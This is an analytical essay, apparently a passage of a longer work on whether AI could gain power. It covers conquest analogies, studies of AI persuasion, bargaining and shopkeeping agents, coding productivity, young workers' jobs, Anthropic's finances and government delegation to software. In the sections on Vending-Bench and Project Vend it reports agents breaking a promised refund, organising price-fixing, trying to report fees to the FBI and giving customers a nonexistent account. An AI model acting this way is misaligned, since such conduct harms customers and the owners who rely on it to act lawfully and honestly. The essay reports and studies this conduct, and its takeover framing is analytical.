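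When asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. Two of the failures are hard to reconcile with an explanation based on skill. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had once sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers important. From 1539 he led about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States, but he conquered nothing lasting and died during the expedition.

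Cortés did badly in Honduras and California after his victory in Mexico. According to HistoryNet, Restall regards him as "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky and survived. If many captains of similar ability try something dangerous, the one who succeeds will look exceptional, much as luck can put moderately talented people among the highest earners.

The same problem arises with companies. Others had charters and ambition but failed, and far fewer people have heard of them than of the East India Company. The Virginia Company lost its charter in 1624 after heavy losses. Between 1698 and 1700, some 2,000 people died in Scotland's attempt to found a trading colony at Darien, in Panama, and the country lost a large part of its savings.

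Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, so failed attempts cannot refute the claim. They are evidence about how likely a takeover would be, but that also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63%. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn. In 1536, four years after Atahualpa's capture, Manco Inca's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, partly by trapping them in mountain passes where horses were of little use. He still could not retake the capital, because by then the Spaniards had a base in the country and many allies.

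## Experiments: can AI systems change minds, strike bargains and run a business?

Cortés had to persuade people to join him, and the East India Company had to trade at a profit. Researchers have tested AI systems at persuasion and commerce, with much smaller stakes. In these tests, though, the experimenter decides who has to listen, who provides the money and what the system is allowed to do.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

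*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a partner, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The team collected 18,978 conversations across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

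The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
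|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An effect of 8 points means that average agreement rose by 8 on the scale, for example from 50 to 58, not that 8% of people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human.

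The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material, with little sign that it understood its audience better than the debaters did.

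The claims didn't have to be true. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

### Persuasion as a skill of its own

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that persuasiveness doesn't simply follow from broad ability. In it, 76,977 British participants talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its effect on people's views. Among commercial models, the link was not reliable. One version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although both of those were thought to be much larger.

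Training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect. The team built a second model to predict how persuasive each reply would be, and had the first model send the highest-rated of at least twelve candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop, so whoever owns the best general model will not necessarily have the most persuasive one. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

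When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

### Opinions, signatures and donations

Most of the effect wears off. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42% of its effect remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the contest with the experts, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect, initially 7.3 points, was too small to detect. Such a lead could still matter if people talked to the same system every day, but the team mostly tested single conversations on each issue.

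Narayanan and Kapoor complain that persuasion tests require no sacrifice from participants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, for which they asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI had less effect on effort. In a dull task where people could click up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, it added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer statistically significant once the team left out a petition on child poverty.

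The AI versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Presenting facts was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised, while the effect on opinions came mostly from those who didn't. An AI that can win over sceptics may therefore be no better than others at getting supporters to act.

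In the experiment with professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but participants had only £1 at stake. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

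### Getting people to listen

Participants in these studies were paid to take part, whereas a campaign has to reach voters before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbots, now several generations old, were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. With both steps included, the estimated cost per persuaded voter was $48 to $74 for a chatbot and $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign could buy more advertising much more easily than it could find more people willing to chat.

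American campaigns tried this in 2026. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, offering a virtual assistant to answer their questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 replied. The Democratic firm Vector Political had about 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Both reply rates are around 1%. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) gives a higher reply rate, 5 to 10% of people, perhaps because one person may get several texts. These are the campaigners' own numbers, and firms that sell the service may overstate them.

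If a campaign texts *N* people, a share *r* reply, and a share *p* of those change their vote, it gains

$$V = N \times r \times p$$

With the Wisconsin numbers and an assumed *p* of 2%, V is 1.1 million × 0.9% × 2%, or about 200 votes, which could decide a very close race. A higher *p* would be optimistic, because votes for well-known candidates are harder to change than views on policy. In an experiment with over 2,000 American adults, chatbots moved preferences between presidential candidates by a couple of points, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

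By the same formula, an advantage in persuasion may matter little. In the experiments, the AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as an elite debater, so replacing the debater with the AI would multiply the votes by about 1.5. Raising the reply rate from 1% to 10% would multiply them by ten. The AI's main advantage for a campaign may be that it can hold 10,000 conversations in one afternoon, which no team of debaters could do.

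People might also resist once they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the work by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was as persuasive when it called itself an AI as when it called itself a human. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. One version of the disclosure showed participants the chatbot's actual instructions. Most American states do not even require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

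Companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience of hundreds of millions of people every week, some of whom ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all relied on the same few models, the suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions a model may argue for. The suppliers would gain influence even though every campaign had equal access. That power would belong to the company rather than the AI system, unless the company had lost control of what its model says.

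### Agents that bargain

Unlike the persuaders in these experiments, who have nothing to lose, a buyer can pay too much. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying this. Some AI agents act for customers and others for businesses. They search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers know which deal would have been best.

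The better models came close to the best possible deals when the search brought up the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options. They also tended to take the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some of the weaker models could be tricked into sending all their payments to a dishonest seller. In such a market, a business would profit more from a fast agent than from a shrewd one until customers' agents learned to compare offers.

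How well an AI agent negotiates depends on its instructions as well as its model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents reached more deals, but domineering agents took a larger share of the gain when they reached one. Experienced human negotiators would recognise this pattern. Much of the agents' skill evidently came from the people who wrote their instructions.

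Neither experiment gives an agent bargaining power of its own, because the agent's owner keeps the gain and can use a different agent for the next deal.

### Agents that keep shop

Running a business requires many easy decisions in a row. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents could manage this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Agents often did worse as the run went on. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But it failed badly in some runs. In one, it thought its orders had arrived early, could not find them, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

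Newer models keep going for much longer. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made a version that simulates a full year and also starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

Some of the improvement came from behaviour that a real owner might regret. Andon Labs had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and when it competed with other agents, it organised a price-fixing agreement. This is weak evidence of a desire for power, since the agent was following its instructions in a simulation. But it shows that a more capable agent can find profitable methods its owner never mentioned, including some that would be illegal for a real shop.

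Agents did less well in a harder test, *AutoVend* (October 2026), in which one agent manages 20 machines in places like factories, campuses and offices. The machines share a warehouse, and every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. In those cases, an owner who only wanted profit would have used the program, which would have cost almost nothing to run. Owners have a financial reason to pay more for broad competence only where narrow tools cannot do the job.

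In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes below cost, and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

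By the end of 2025, Anthropic had moved the shop to newer models, given it better tools for tracking costs, and added a second agent as its manager. The shop mostly stopped having weeks that lost money. Because the company changed the model and the tools together, we can't say how much of the gain came from the model. Customers could still take advantage of the shopkeeper. When The Wall Street Journal put a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

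This tempers the persuasion results, because a system that can change a stranger's mind about tax policy can also be easily talked into giving away snacks. Models learn in training to be helpful, which pleases users but costs a shopkeeper money. Anyone who holds power has to refuse people who press for favours, and an agent that cannot refuse would struggle to keep whatever it gained.

### Paid freelance work

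An agent could sell its work instead of running a business. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. The projects had taken people nearly 29 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version of each project.

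The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Other projects came back with broken files, missing parts or amateurish work. Agents have improved greatly since then, especially on long tasks, so 2.5% is not a good estimate for the end of 2026.

The low figure still helps explain why pay can lag behind ability. If a client accepts a share *q* of deliveries, somebody has to inspect about 1/*q* deliveries to find one that is usable. At 2.5% that is 40 inspections, which may cost more than hiring a person. At 50% it is two, and at 90% about 1.1. An agent could therefore go from nearly worthless to a serious competitor without becoming much better at any single part of the work. But it would still have to find clients, which requires an account in somebody's name.

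### Knowledge that did not reach the outcome

In two other trials, the model could produce all or much of the answer by itself, but its users did not benefit. Advanced models had outperformed experts on written tests about planning and correcting biology experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the ordinary internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

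Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success would have made the groups equal. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It could not rule out a modest benefit, and the group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

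Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a similar gap in medicine in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to effective human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of imaginary patients and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on their usual methods, such as a search engine.

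Users often left out important symptoms, and the models usually offered several possibilities without making clear which one mattered. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024. A newer one might ask about the missing symptoms, as a doctor would. Such questions would improve the conversation, which was the main limit on results in this study, but they would do less for a beginner who has never handled the equipment.

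### What the experimenters supplied

AI systems' competence at tasks carried over to practical results best in persuasion, where the other person only had to read the model's text. It carried over worst where a user had to describe the problem properly or do something physical. Running a shop fell in between, because an agent can order stock by email but a person has to put it on the shelf.

In every setting, the experimenters also provided things that a system would have to obtain some other way:

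| Setting | What the experimenters supplied | Who supplies it outside a study |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People paid to stay and talk | A campaign, a charity or a chatbot company |
| Simulated market | Buyers, sellers, and payments that always went through | The market's operator, banks and courts |
| Office shop | Starting money, premises, and people to fill the shelves | An owner, a landlord and workers |
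| Freelance projects | A clear brief for a job somebody had already won | Clients, usually through a website that checks who is selling |

Money is the most important of these, because it can buy most of the rest. An agent with a steady profit could pay for a million text messages or hire someone to stock shelves. So the shop trials bear more directly than the persuasion contests on whether a system could gain influence for itself, although the AI performed far better in the contests. But any profit from the office shop would have gone to the companies that ran it, and they could replace the model or close the store at any time.

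## AI at work: what has changed in output, jobs and income

The office shop needed people to stock its shelves, but software can reach its users without physical work. If skill at a task easily produces economic results anywhere, it should do so in programming. Software companies also record every change to their code, so researchers can see how much of a gain remains at each step.

### A company that ordered a doubling

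In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's software, which colleagues normally check before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

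AI accounts for only part of that rise, because other things at the company changed too. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI had raised each developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of 14 to 18% from adoption. Neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools, and it kept growing for months. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

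The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it paid for AI tools without limits and much of its code was recent. Adoption raised output by 44% in code begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, a gain that could have been due to chance. Old software may delay the gains from AI, somewhat as old factory buildings delayed the gains from the electric motor.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company's number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company dealt with this mostly by giving the checking to AI as well. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented less and simply approved pull requests more often.

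The bridge inspector's power to refuse became more valuable as the rest of the work got faster, and the law requires the inspector's approval. The reviewers seemed to be in the same position, but nothing comparable stopped the company from letting AI review its code.

So far the company has seen no obvious drop in quality, as the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. That is weak reassurance, because a security hole or a tangled design can take years to cause trouble, and He and colleagues could not measure either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns its investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with AI agents, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

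### Where the gain shrinks

Developers who submit twice as many pull requests may not deliver twice as much to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of the work for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

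| Measure | What it counts | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for the shared code | 2.5 |
| Projects | Separate pieces of software worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for use | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by how badly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work, and higher numbers mean that one can more easily replace the other. Suppose a product depends equally on code *A* and on human effort *H*, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

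$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the most that extra code alone can add. Doubling both doubles the output. The example assumes equal weights for code and human effort, and the paper's model repeats this step at every stage. It shows why a huge increase in code can lead to almost no increase in output at the final stage.

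The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but has hardly changed on a fourth site, SourceForge. Judging by ratings or downloads, people did not use new apps more in the first three months after launch on any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them.

These measures miss some of the benefit. A release may contain more features than it used to, an existing app may improve, and companies write a lot of software for their own use that they never release. The finding is therefore good evidence that publicly released software has not grown in proportion to the amount of code written, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside firms.

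Anthropic's own figures show a similar pattern. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average engineer there wrote 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The periods differ, and most of the revenue growth probably came from demand for better models, so the comparison shows only that the amount of code is a poor guide to income.

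### Adoption by other firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. When the series began in September 2023, 3.7% said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). A firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so a jump between the two can't be read as growth in AI use. With the wording unchanged, the share of firms saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

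That is steady rather than explosive growth, and "use" may mean very little. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as the company that ordered a doubling. McKinsey surveys larger firms about results, and 37% reported any effect of AI on profit in 2026, the same share as a year earlier. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so those firms could be gaining much more than before. But if AI were already transforming most businesses, more of them should be reporting an effect on profit.

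### The dispute over young workers

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far, and the debate is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

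Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing young employees, and base pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, but much less of what people learn on the job.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, so firms whose staff work from home have reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the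 share of new hires that go to juniors. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

The timing of the fall in junior hiring also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York linked the rise in graduate unemployment to remote jobs and found that AI did not explain it, as OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports.

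The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they affect nearly the same jobs. Rankings of occupations by exposure to each have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work up to June 2026. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find persists when they allow for remote work, but it shrinks when they allow for education and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

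The widening of the gap, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as evidence that AI is a cause, is weaker evidence than it looks. If firms cut their hiring of beginners once, in 2022, and then kept it at the lower level, the gap would still widen until about 2026, because the people hired before the cut would take four years to age out of the group aged 22 to 25. Their better evidence is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that pattern. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say whether it explains most of it or a small part.

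*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds in American survey data that the decline falls on young workers without a degree. Occupations exposed to AI include a lot of office and administrative work, and 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree.

Denmark offers a more direct test, because researchers there can link government earnings records to surveys of who uses AI, instead of guessing from job titles. According to Lambert and Schindler, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But their data run only to about the end of 2024, before agents could write most of a company's code, so the result applies more to chatbots than to the systems of 2026.

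### Who is paid

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which required it to publish its finances. Its filing is much firmer evidence than that autumn's press reports of OpenAI's revenue, which relied on unnamed sources.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
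| July to September 2026 | about $17 billion |

The last figure is the nine-month total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* minus the first-half total. Part-year figures are normally unaudited, even in a filing of this kind.

More than half of the money went on computing. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, gives $8.9 billion of computing costs against $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Only $2.4 billion of that was for serving paying customers, and most of the rest presumably went on developing new models. After its other costs, the company made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). (The net loss was $104 billion over nine months, but most of it is an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that their holders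 can exchange for shares, and what it owes them on paper grew as the shares became more valuable.)

The suppliers can expect far more. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. That is about thirteen years of its revenue at the latest quarter's rate. The sellers include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and the chip designers AMD and Broadcom. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, lends to it, buys from it and competes with it, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other companies are spending heavily too. Cyprus Mail reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

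Some of the money goes to the company's owners. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering. A special share also gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

Customers pay because they expect to gain more than they spend. At the company that ordered a doubling, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. We don't know whether the company earned more as a result, but $856 is small next to a programmer's monthly salary. Grandhi notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can switch to a cheaper model. That limits Anthropic's share of the gain, as competition among the experts limited theirs in the licence example.

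The models themselves get none of this. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. A human team with that record could have asked for a large raise, but Claude holds no shares and draws no wage. It also lacks the security of a valued employee. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of the revenue for July to September, so a model could bring in billions of dollars in spring and be largely replaced by autumn.

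Computing power keeps AI systems running and makes their successors more capable, but it is pay only in the sense that oats were pay for a carter's horse, which had no say in how many it got. Still, a growing part of the economy depends on AI expanding. Anthropic must keep increasing its sales to meet commitments it has already made, and suppliers, lenders and shareholders would lose money if growth slowed. That gives people a strong interest in using more AI, whether or not any AI system wants anything.

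### Slow diffusion or the start of something fast

Much of this evidence is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread over decades. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. The gain in programming also shrinks at the kind of human and organisational steps they describe.

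These may instead be the first months of a much faster change. Most of the studies end before the autumn of 2026, and the tools improved while the researchers were collecting their data. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised them by 180% and 30%. The company that ordered a doubling got one in ten months, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around motors. The company also removed its bottleneck as soon as it began to cause problems. Revenue from customers has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI, so existing users must be using it much more.

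Both readings fit what has happened so far, partly because a bottleneck produces the same figures in either case while it lasts. Between autocomplete and the newest agents, the share of the coding gain that reached releases fell from a quarter (10 out of 40) to a sixth (30 out of 180). This somewhat favours slow diffusion, since the later stages have not yet kept up with faster coding. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from about 145% in the second quarter to about 46% in the third. But growth of 46% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

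Several of these figures should move differently over the next few years:

| Figure | Latest value | If diffusion is slow | If rapid change has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in releases, against rise in commits | 30%, against 180% | Releases stay far behind | Releases catch up as AI takes over review and testing |
| Use of new apps | No increase | Little change | Use rises along with the number of apps |
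| Employment gap at ages 22 to 25 | 19% | Levels off around 2027 | Keeps widening and reaches experienced workers |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% | Rises a few points a year | Rises sharply, with larger effects |

The third row needs careful interpretation because job losses may appear before new jobs do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues for this pattern and traces how successive groups of new firms added to American employment after 1978. If AI follows the same pattern, employment could fall for several years and then recover, and a forecaster would see only the losses during the decline. A gap that spreads to experienced workers would show that AI is replacing them faster than before, but not that new jobs will fail to appear.

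AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy, because it could stall either if customers found the systems less useful than they hoped or if competition made the systems so cheap that everybody used them and nobody paid much. Output per hour across the whole economy is a better measure. If it jumped before 2030 as it did in American factories in the 1920s, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to spread. Finding out who gained from such a jump would also require tracking the share of output that goes to workers.

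## Authority, law and politics: where AI already has influence

The software company that let AI review its code delegated a decision that mostly concerned its own products. Social networks and governments have delegated decisions that affect far more people, often to programs much simpler than a language model.

| Case | Who set the aim | Who can overrule the system | Why it got the job |
|---|---|---|---|
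| Recommendation feeds | The platform's owner, who sells advertising | The owner's engineers, and users to a small extent | Nobody could rank billions of posts by hand, and good ranking keeps people on the site |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Ministers who wanted to recover benefit payments | Officials and courts | It was cheap and fast, though bad at the task |
| Diella, Albania, since 2025 | The prime minister | The prime minister and his officials | The promise of tenders without favouritism, and publicity |

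### Feeds and debt notices

A recommendation feed determines which of thousands of posts a user sees first. Farrell and Shalizi note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the models behind feeds are much cheaper to retrain than large language models. A company can therefore change a feed's model quickly when it wants a different result.

Ranked social media feeds are good at holding attention, but it is less clear that they change minds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this around the 2020 American election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment could not test what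 happens when everybody's feed changes, or how years of ranked posts affect a country.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had far more serious effects with far less skill. It looked for people who had received too much in benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the program assumed an income of A$1,000 a fortnight even for the months on benefits, and the government demanded money that the person did not owe. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people before conceding in court in 2019 that the method had no legal basis.

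Robodebt had almost no competence, so its effects came entirely from the government's authority to collect debts. Lazar treats a program that only applies fixed rules as a tool, and says the people it affects are subject to whoever put it in place.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI minister called Diella that would manage and award all public tenders, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) reports that Rama said it needed no pay and had no cousins, "because cousins are a big issue in Albania". Corruption in tenders also stands in the way of Albania's entry into the European Union, which Rama has promised for 2030. These reasons concern cost and corruption, and have little to do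 with skill at judging bids.

El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama has also said the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Even that had hardly begun a year later. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. In October 2026 a minister promised that procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026). Diella may therefore never have decided a tender.

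Prosecutors investigating rigged tenders had the head and deputy head of the state agency that built Diella put under house arrest. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella to rig tenders. A program has no relatives to favour, but it offers little protection against corruption if the people who run it can choose what data it receives.

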